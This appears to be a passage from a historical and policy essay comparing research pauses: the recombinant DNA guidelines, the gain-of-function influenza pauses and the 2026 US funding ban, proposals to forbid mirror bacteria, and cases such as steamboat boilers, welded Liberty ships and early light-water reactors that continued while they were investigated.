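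Experts on gut bacteria and infection examined the question more thoroughly at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. According to Talbot, they agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease. Curtiss, who had once wanted stricter limits, had also come to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for looser rules. Much of this conclusion came from biology that infectious disease specialists already knew, so researchers might have reached it sooner if more of those specialists had been at Asilomar.

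Permitted research also helped biologists assess the danger. Using recombinant DNA, they helped to discover that animal genes contain *introns*, stretches that a cell has to cut out before it can use the gene's instructions. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so most animal genes inserted at random into *E. coli* would produce nothing useful or harmful.

### The polyoma experiments

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. In 1976 NIH virologists planned to put its genes into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice and see whether the mice became infected. If they did, gene splicing might be able to turn a harmless gut bacterium into a carrier of a tumour virus. Polyoma suited the test because it infects mice very easily.

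The researchers also needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than the complete virus. Even so, injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was enough, on average, to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This mattered because people were most likely to take in an escaped gut bacterium by swallowing it.

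The team published its main results in *Science* in March 1979. Mice did not become infected when they were fed live *E. coli* carrying the viral genes, or when they were injected with plasmid DNA that contained a single copy of those genes. However, some forms of the spliced DNA contained two copies joined end to end, from which a mouse's cells could recover a complete viral genome. Injections of these forms did infect some mice, although far less readily than the virus itself.

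The historian Susan Wright has argued that the virologists chose the test partly for its political effect. In an archive at MIT, she found a transcript of their 1976 planning meeting, which a column in Grist quotes. One speaker said that using known pathogens would be politically the wrong direction, "even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". A third called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". They settled on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to do harm. According to the column, some animals still became infected, no major journal published this finding, and the NIH told the press in 1979 that such research was perfectly safe.

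The quotations are damaging because they show that at least some of the virologists wanted a reassuring result. The charge of suppression is weaker, because the papers in Science reported the infections from injected DNA. There is also a scientific defence of using weakened bacteria. The guidelines required such strains for risky work, so the test showed whether the work was safe as laboratories would do it. Anyone who took the original fear seriously would also hesitate to put tumour-virus genes into a vigorous pathogen.

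But the experiment gave good evidence about only one virus in one kind of weakened bacterium. The results might have been different with a hardier bacterium or another virus, so they did not justify calling the whole field perfectly safe.

### Relaxing the rules

The NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines on 22 December 1978, after 18 months of drafts, scientific meetings and public comment. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. A note on Fredrickson's diary attributes the easing for E. coli K-12 to a growing recognition that inserting foreign DNA into it did not create the hazards people had feared. The polyoma papers were not yet in print, so the published case for the change rested mainly on the Falmouth consensus and similar arguments.

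The revision also created a procedure for further changes, which the 1976 rules had lacked. Anyone could propose an amendment. The NIH would publish it for comment, the advisory committee would debate it in public, and an official would decide. The rules then changed about every three months. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

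In 1980 and 1981 the advisory committee considered proposals to abolish itself and make the remaining rules voluntary. Several supporters of these proposals had helped organise Asilomar. Fredrickson resisted and kept the committee, but continued to loosen the rules. By the August 1982 version, many more experiments were exempt and fewer needed advance approval.

The Berg letter had asked the NIH to oversee a programme of experiments to measure the risk. The agency did not propose a formal plan until April 1979, nearly five years later and four months after it had started to relax the rules. The polyoma work was finished by then, but the order of events suggests that the NIH was acting on expert judgement as much as on new measurements. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

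This good record does not show that the moratorium was a mistake. In 1974 nobody could reliably estimate the danger, and Berg's staff had already shown how easily a laboratory virus could get into people. The case against the rules of 1976 to 1978 is stronger, because the evidence about K-12 was improving and the NIH could not act on it quickly. By the start of 1979 even Singer, an early advocate of caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

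### What the delay cost

The moratorium itself delayed little research, because it lasted seven months and covered only some gene-splicing experiments while others continued. The guidelines lasted much longer and affected many more people. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters thinks that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He does not explain this figure, and his three terms on the committee may have inclined him to a low estimate. It is still the best estimate available, though it covers the whole period of regulation, not only the moratorium.

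The rules also took up a lot of officials' time. Fredrickson, who ran the country's main medical research agency, estimated that he spent at least half his working hours on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978. Universities had to find money for special laboratories, and there were few high-containment rooms to share.

The burden was especially uneven in the race to make human insulin. Copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team ended up working with rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used the plasmid pBR322 to copy the rat insulin gene early in 1977, before the NIH had certified the plasmid. His colleagues realised the mistake on 4 February, but work with the bacteria continued until March, and the laboratory destroyed them only later. The group then published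 a paper saying that it had used a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted this because the NIH had certified that plasmid only three weeks before the group finished the experiment. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech, the company Boyer had founded in 1976, found a legal way around the problem. The rules were strict about natural human genes because a fragment of human DNA might bring something unknown with it. Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, so it contained only what they had put there and the restrictions did not apply. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had influenced this change of plan. In September 1978 Genentech and its partners got bacteria to make human insulin, three months before the NIH first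 relaxed its rules. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have done this first.

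## Altered influenza viruses and mirror bacteria

In 2012 influenza researchers agreed to put off experiments that worried people, as Paul Berg's colleagues had done in 1974. Two groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published results to make one. The researchers' moratorium lasted about a year. The US government stopped funding similar work from October 2014 to December 2017, suspended some of it again in 2025, and in July 2026 announced a ban on funding the most dangerous kinds. The ban also covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

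Biologists call these experiments *gain-of-function* research, a term whose vagueness has caused continuing trouble. It can mean any change that gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are routine. The argument is about the few that might produce a virus capable of starting a pandemic.

### Two pauses

The researchers imposed the first pause on themselves, and it covered only certain work with H5N1. In *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, Akst traces it to the publicity over the ferret results. The pause gave officials time to decide what to do about the two unpublished papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, met in closed session in March 2012 to review revised versions (NSABB, 2012). Both papers were in print by the end of June.

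*Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft report by a working group of the same board, the NSABB, lists what else came of that year. Two federal agencies wrote new safety guidelines for laboratories handling such viruses, and in February 2013 the health department issued a framework for deciding which of these bird flu projects to fund. These rules were useful, but they did not establish how likely a virus was to escape. Three years later, the working group still complained that very little data existed on laboratory accidents.

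Accidents set off the second pause. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. Neither incident involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they suggested that even respected laboratories were less careful than people had assumed. On 17 October the government stopped releasing new money for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. (SARS and MERS are serious lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.)

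The U.S. Government (2014) set out the terms in an FAQ. Work under existing government contracts stopped, but scientists with existing grants could choose whether to stop. Computer modelling and the tracking of natural flu strains could continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. By the end the official count was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and officials had exempted 10 of them. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that the remaining 11 were eight influenza projects and three MERS projects, and that the pause had covered some work on better seasonal flu vaccines. If that is right, the pause was too broad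 at first and the government used exemptions to narrow it.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy for funding such research. This was an odd condition because officials could meet it without learning anything about the danger. Adopting the policy took 38 months instead of the planned 12.

### Why the risk estimates stayed in dispute

The NIH commissioned a study from the company Gryphon Scientific to find out how dangerous the work was. The study's lead investigator presented the results to the NSABB in January 2016. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes an eight-month project covering laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits.

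Gryphon mostly estimated how much the chance of a laboratory starting a pandemic would change if it worked with an altered virus instead of a natural one, rather than the chance itself. As with recombinant DNA, harm required a chain of events, in this case starting with a laboratory accident. Gryphon could model how a virus would spread once it escaped, but nobody had good figures for how often such accidents happen.

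Gryphon's method could estimate how many times riskier an altered virus was than a natural one, but it could not reliably estimate the natural virus's own risk. That starting figure affects whether the altered virus's risk is acceptable. If a laboratory working with the natural virus has a one in a billion chance each year of starting an outbreak, an altered virus that is ten times as risky raises the chance to one in 100 million, which many people would accept. If the chance starts at one in a thousand, an alteration that only doubles it raises it to one in 500, which few people would accept.

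The results also depended on which natural virus Gryphon chose for comparison. For pandemic influenza, it began with the 1918 pandemic strain, reasoning that the government allowed research on that strain and so must consider the risk acceptable. If a mild strain had a risk score of 1, the 1918 strain 100 and an altered strain 200, the altered strain would be 200 times as risky as the mild one but only twice as risky as the 1918 strain. The NSABB's working group thought that a roughly twofold difference could fall within the study's margin of uncertainty.

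Nobody could estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack either, so Gryphon assumed that an attacker had infected one or ten people and estimated what might follow. It did not quantify the benefits of gain-of-function research, but it found areas where the research seemed to offer something no other method could.

A reader could therefore accept the whole study and still take either side. The working group thought it thorough and generally well done, and reached some conclusions that did not depend on the missing numbers. It concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight: work that could create a virus both very good at spreading among people and likely to cause serious disease. It also concluded that some experiments should not go ahead at all, because the benefits did not justify the risks, and that the government should look for ways to oversee all such work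 in the United States, whoever paid for it. The full board met on 24 May 2016 to finalise the advice, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016).

The working group also suggested that the government consider collecting data on laboratory accidents. Such data would have addressed the largest gap in Gryphon's calculations. Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, officials could have started gathering this evidence in October 2014 without allowing any of the paused experiments.

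### Lifting the pause

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued its review framework (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). From then on, senior officials would review any proposal to make a potential pandemic virus more contagious or more harmful. They would ask whether the science was sound, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well.

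Francis Collins, the NIH director, did not consider this much of a change. Officials had approved some gain-of-function studies case by case throughout the pause, and the framework standardized the process.

Supporters of the research argued that nature would produce dangerous strains anyway. Samuel Stanley, the NSABB's chairman, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist". If virologists know which changes make a virus more dangerous, they can recognise those changes in a wild strain and start preparing. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist in Rotterdam whose experiments had helped start the controversy, was pleased and hoped to resubmit proposals that the American funding pause had held up.

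The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, thought the altered viruses had done almost nothing to prepare anyone for a pandemic. He worried more about human error than faulty equipment, because an infected laboratory worker can carry a virus out of the building. He called the framework "a small step forward" but thought a proper review ought to reject these experiments, and he wanted the restrictions extended to privately funded research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

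Lipsitch also saw a problem with asking whether safer methods exist. A dangerous experiment may be the only way to find out whether a particular natural strain could become highly contagious, so its sponsor can truthfully report that no alternative exists, even if the answer is not worth the risk.

The benefits were probably the easier half of the dispute to settle. Defenders could have cited a vaccine or a timely warning that depended on an altered virus, and critics could have checked whether health officials would have acted differently without it. But Gryphon's study did not quantify the benefits, and in 2017 each side was still asserting its own view.

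### The order of May 2025 and the ban of July 2026

The two sides briefly moved closer together in May 2024, when the government announced more detailed rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and other scientists who had warned against obstructing useful virus research were also largely optimistic.

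In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and directed officials to replace those rules with a stricter policy. Two days later, the NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones (Reason, 2025). Ebright praised the order as a "major step", but some other critics of the research were disappointed that it did not ban the funding outright.

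The suspensions reached well beyond influenza. A Chinese article on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that people had feared since 2012.

The replacement policy took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and falls into any of seven categories. These include making a microbe more harmful, helping it to spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers all microbes rather than a fixed list. An independent board will review borderline proposals, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money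 for up to five years.

The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board. The policy allows 90 days for the board, 120 days for guidance to research institutions and 180 days for guidance from each department, so the last deadline falls in January 2027. A project suspended in June 2025 would wait about a year and a half to learn whether it could continue, even if officials met every deadline.

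Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but they have not said what evidence would lead them to lift the ban. They present it as a settled judgement that some research should never happen, so it isn't a pause for understanding in the sense used here. The ban stops only federal funding, and officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would need new legislation.

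In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The next day, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the ban covered several broad categories of research and that losing them would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

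Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for years, was not satisfied either. He said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The problem is vague phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences". A researcher has to decide before applying whether an experiment might have such consequences, which is close to the question Gryphon could not answer in 2016.

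### Cells of reversed handedness

The July policy mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, as an example of making a microbe more harmful. The scientific debate about them had begun in earnest nineteen months earlier.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, which have the same parts but do not fit the same glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

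On its own, such a cell should work as well as an ordinary one, but the danger comes from its contact with other organisms. Immune systems detect and attack bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

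Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Chemists can produce some mirror-image molecules, but a living cell needs a vast number of them working together. Biologists have not built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least ten years away and would need large investments. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Glickstein (2026) uses the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which the research organisation RAND published in November.

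Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Stanley defended the influenza research by arguing that such viruses will arise naturally anyway. That argument does not apply to mirror bacteria, because there will be none to prepare for unless people build them.

### The call not to try

The article in *Science* had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. Some had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. This makes their warning more persuasive than one from people with nothing to give up, although abandoning a distant goal is a smaller sacrifice than closing a working laboratory.

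"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". It called for a ban on research with that aim and asked funders not to support it. It also proposed limits on some of the components needed to build the bacteria, and asked governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain materials.

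Adamala and colleagues rejected the Asilomar solution of weakened bacteria and secure laboratories. They reasoned that laboratories have accidents, and that once somebody had shown a mirror bacterium was possible, others could make one without the safeguards.

They would leave a good deal of research alone:

- Chemists could go on making mirror-image molecules for medicines. BBC Science Focus explains that these seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction.
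- Biologists could go on trying to build cells of ordinary handedness, since much of that work does not lead directly to a mirror bacterium.
- Researchers could study the danger itself, for example by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as they made neither a mirror bacterium nor its key components.

### Meetings, reports and a funding ban

The authors had promised a wider discussion and began to organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists events at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, commented on another workshop, about laboratory safety and security.

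The National Academies published the proceedings of the workshop as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They disclose that the Dialogues Fund had asked for the workshop, so the people who raised the alarm also prompted one of the main official examinations of it. The proceedings record doubts as well as support, but they give the views of individual speakers rather than the academies' conclusions.

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called for a global forum to agree on rules and limits, according to ECOticias. The American funding ban followed in July, which seems quick for a danger that may be decades away. The ban is only a condition on federal grants, and no government had passed a law against creating mirror life when the policy came out.

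RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be impossible and destabilising, because the materials and skills are spread around the world. It recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, China above all, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 provoked such competition from Soviet physicists. The July policy does not forbid international collaboration in general, but it makes this cooperation harder because it also bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", including China.

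### Objections to the warning

Some scientists suspect that the danger is further off or less certain than the warning suggests. At the National Academies' workshop, speakers said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that can reproduce. Others stressed how much remains unknown, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. There was also a call for research to narrow the gap between experts' estimates. These were individual speakers' views, which neither the National Academies nor the workshop as a whole endorsed.

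The point about natural barriers is a weak argument against banning the final step, making a mirror bacterium. A ban has almost no downside if nobody can make one, and the barriers offer no protection if somebody can. But the uncertainty does weaken the case for limits on earlier steps, because those limits have drawbacks whether or not the danger is real.

The scope of any restrictions is therefore harder to settle than whether to build the organism. Drug developers and people hoping to build a mirror cell can use the same chemistry, and monitoring purchases would affect people who have no interest in mirror life. Arizona State University's science policy centre, CSPO, asked at its own workshop how governance could keep up "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". Adamala and colleagues tried to address this concern by opposing new restrictions on molecules made for other purposes.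 They also wanted governments to review the limits regularly as science opened up new routes to a mirror cell, so chemistry allowed in 2026 might not be allowed in 2036.

### Stopping work under way, and stopping before it starts

The influenza pauses interrupted researchers who already had grants, staff and unfinished experiments. Eleven projects went without new federal money for up to three years after 2014, and about 40 lost their federal money in 2025. Nobody seems to have calculated what the public lost. It may have lost very little, as Lipsitch would expect, or it may have lost knowledge useful in the next outbreak.

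A stop proposed before work begins avoids nearly all of this. The Biologist reports that Adamala and colleagues, who issued the warning, do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a ban would not close any laboratory. The main loss would be a possible way to make mirror-image medicines, which Adamala and colleagues think drug makers can produce by other means. If they are wrong, patients many years from now will lack medicines they could have had, probably without knowing it.

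But an early stop has to last much longer. The 2014 pause needed a few American agencies to cooperate for three years, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria would have to hold for decades in every capable country, even as advances in drug chemistry and cell biology made the bacteria easier to build. American policy on gain-of-function research changed direction in 2014, 2017 and 2025, which suggests that a ban would be hard to sustain for that long.

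The influenza pauses from 2014 onwards could end once officials had written rules, even if they had learned little about the risk. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the 2024 paper that warned against creating mirror bacteria, asked for evidence instead. That is a better condition in principle for ending a pause, but the paper did not specify how much evidence would be compelling or who would judge it. Experiments with mirror molecules could show that immune systems cope better than feared, which would remove one of the main reasons for concern. Those experiments would not show how a living mirror bacterium would behave in soil or seawater, and the proposed ban would prevent anyone from making one to find out.

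## Fields that carried on while they investigated

People investigated four technologies while still building or using them, and these cases serve as a comparison for the fields that stopped. American steamboat owners kept running boilers for decades despite repeated explosions. During the Second World War, American shipyards kept launching welded ships after some had snapped in two. In the 1960s, electricity companies ordered nuclear reactors several times larger than any they had run. In 1960, the American aviation regulator let an airliner model keep flying, at reduced speed, after two of the planes had lost their wings.

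### Steamboat boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed going higher because he expected boilers to burst. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. These suited the Mississippi and its tributaries, where wood was plentiful but money and skilled mechanics were scarce. The first explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. By 1848 there had been 233, with 2,562 deaths, according to an official count cited by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson in an essay reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a historian's estimate of 3,270 deaths.

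Most explosions happened at or near landings. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but crews kept the fires burning to save time. According to a document printed by the U.S. Congress, western boats also leaned over at their many stops, which could leave the flues (the hot pipes running through the boiler) bare of water. Bare iron overheats and weakens until ordinary pressure can burst it. Crews knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but not why. *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a letter published in Scientific American, also describes some crews hanging extra weights on the safety valves to hold them closed when they did not want another boat to beat them.

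The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, offered a medal in 1827 for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody won it. In 1830 an explosion at Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury Secretary agreed to pay for the institute's experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes them as the first private research that the federal government funded. Alexander Bache, who supervised the work, had estimated the cost at about $1,500.

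Bache's team built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further, although many engineers believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. They also disproved the theory that water in a hot boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. Blowing up boilers in a quarry showed them that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. French law required metal plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler grew too hot. The team found these plugs unreliable because steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, so Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube.

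The institute sent its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837, with recommendations for inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress did not pass a law until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes the slow response to opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about the causes, and doubts about Congress's power to interfere with private property.

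The U.S. Congress's 1838 law required inspectors to be skilled and to have no stake in making steam engines, but gave them no standard to apply. Boat owners paid them $5 an inspection, their only income from the job, and many inspections were superficial or fraudulent. The institute's findings also reached few people on the rivers. There were only 500 copies of the report, apart from the version in the institute's own journal.

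The 1852 law created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case. The law barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

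Langlois and colleagues give yearly accident rates and travel for the western rivers, which yield these approximate totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before any federal law | 90 | 940 | 67 | 0.27 |
| 1839–1852, under the weak law | 151 | 1,560 | 111 | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860, under the strong law | 47 | 580 | 72 | 0.03 |

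The risk per mile fell by about two-thirds between the first two periods. Langlois and colleagues find that the 1838 law had no measurable effect, and credit the decline to mechanics, who made many small improvements, and to researchers such as Bache. But travel grew so quickly that more people died each year. Newspaper readers saw more deaths than ever, even though the problem would have seemed to be solving itself if judged only by the risk per mile.

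The 1852 law reduced explosions. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, and their figures imply that without the law there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the actual 47. At the period's average of 12 deaths per explosion, the law would have saved about 1,000 lives. This figure is rough, partly because a pump that kept feeding water while the boat was stopped had come into wide use just before 1852 and may have prevented some explosions. But when Langlois and colleagues assumed that the improvement began in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, which supports crediting the law.

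The main remedies were known long before the law was passed. In 1817 a committee advising Philadelphia's city council recommended pressure tests and a locked safety valve, but the state legislature ignored the recommendations. Most of the avoidable deaths after the mid-1830s therefore came from a failure to enforce known precautions rather than a lack of research.

Congress could have banned high-pressure boilers, and the House discussed doing so in 1824. A ban might not have helped much, because up to 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people. It would also have held back a form of transport that grew from 50 million person-miles in 1825 to almost 2.8 billion in 1860. Requiring the pressure tests would have been cheaper and probably more effective.

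In the early 1990s, Leveson used this history to argue for more caution with software that controls dangerous machines. She recommended keeping such software simple, adding complexity slowly and retaining independent mechanical safeguards. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had replaced its mechanical safeguards with software, and several patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. But Leveson did not want to halt the use of such software. She noted that Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam had only delayed its use in Britain, and she preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, an engineer who designed safety devices for high-voltage electricity instead of opposing its use. She acknowledged that safety devices had failed on steamboats because their designers did not understand boilers and had misjudged the people running the boilers.

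### Welded ships in wartime

At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady*, which had just finished its sea trials, broke in two at a dock in Portland, Oregon. People heard the bang a mile away. The harbour was calm, the water was at about 4°C and the air at about −3°C. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 newtons per square millimetre, less than a third of the stress at which ordinary ship steel begins to stretch permanently.

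Steel usually stretches before it breaks, and the stretching absorbs energy and slows any crack. Below a certain temperature, many steels hardly stretch, so a crack that starts at a notch or a bad weld can run through them almost instantly. Engineers call this *brittle fracture*. In a riveted ship, a crack tends to stop at the edge of a plate, because the next plate is a separate piece of metal. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack can run all the way around the hull.

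American yards welded ships because welding was faster than riveting. They built more than 2,500 Liberty cargo ships and about 500 tankers like the *Schenectady*. After another tanker broke in two off New York in March 1943, the government set up a board of investigation. In its final report, in 1946, the board counted fractures in 970 of 4,694 welded merchant ships. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* points out that only 25 had a complete fracture. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

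The yards kept building because the armed forces needed the ships. The U.S. Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, described an "imperative need for ships and more ships" for the Mediterranean, the Pacific and the invasion of Europe in its *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1944* (1945). It completed 1,881 vessels in the year covered by the report. A six-month halt at that rate would have left the Allies with over 900 fewer ships, while fractures destroyed eight in the whole war.

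The yards could keep building Liberty ships without welding every seam. One yard in Baltimore riveted the long seams between the hull plates of all 384 of its Liberty ships. The pressure for speed also affected workmanship. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that some of the famous productivity gains came from lowering quality.

Engineers found a stopgap before they fully understood the fractures. They cut slots in the deck and sides of a ship and riveted steel straps over them. A crack that reached a slot had no more metal to run through, and the strap carried the load across the gap. These *crack arresters* worked the same way whether a crack had started at a bad weld or a sharp corner. The yards also reinforced the corners of cargo hatches, and by mid-1944 the Maritime Commission had changed some of its welding procedures because of its research.

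After the war, the government began to require some changes to Liberty ships that had previously only been recommended. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1946) announced that the ships would need reinforced hatch corners and certain other alterations to pass their annual inspections. The deadline was 1 April for ships carrying passengers and 30 June for the rest.

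The board concluded that the fractures began at notches in steel that was too sensitive to them at the temperatures the ships met. The standards of the day did not screen out such steel, because they tested how strong it was and how far it stretched when pulled slowly. The National Bureau of Standards used the Charpy test, which measures how much energy a notched bar absorbs when a swinging hammer breaks it. Of 83 pieces of plate from damaged ships, only eight were still tough enough at 7°C. In the ships, cracks had started in plates that absorbed little energy in the test and stopped in plates that absorbed more.

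By the early 1950s engineers treated 20 joules in this test as the dividing line for ship steel. Further research showed that the figure did not hold for steels with a different composition or heat treatment.

None of this fixed the ships already at sea. The tanker *Capitan* broke in two off the American coast in December 1948, after the air temperature fell about 35°F in twelve hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to old cracks beside a weld, formed when something bumped the ship's side. In a covering letter, the government's Ship Structure Committee admitted that crack arresters were "only a defensive solution", but research had found nothing else that would work on existing ships. In February 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke in two in a storm off Cape Cod, although both had the four arresters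 the rules required, according to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021).

### Light-water reactors

A *light-water reactor* uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and sustain the chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6.5 percent of the reactor's full-power heat output. A plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity produces about 600 megawatts of heat, so its fuel still produces about 40 megawatts just after shutdown. In a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the fuel still produces about 200. If the reactor loses its cooling water, this heat can melt the fuel.

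In 1963, when no American commercial reactor generated as much as 300 megawatts, General Electric sold a plant of more than 500 megawatts at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each. Oyster Creek did not start commercial operation until December 1969, and by then utilities had ordered dozens of larger reactors based on calculations and experience with much smaller plants.

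The change in size undermined an important safety assumption. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactive material even if the fuel melted. In 1966 government advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through this shell. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems, which were meant to flood the core if a main pipe burst, but nobody had tested one at full scale.

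In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. Most of the emergency water rushed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. Reactor makers objected that the model was too small and too simple to show how a real plant would behave. They were partly right, but they had no full-scale results, so they were relying on calculations that the test had put in doubt.

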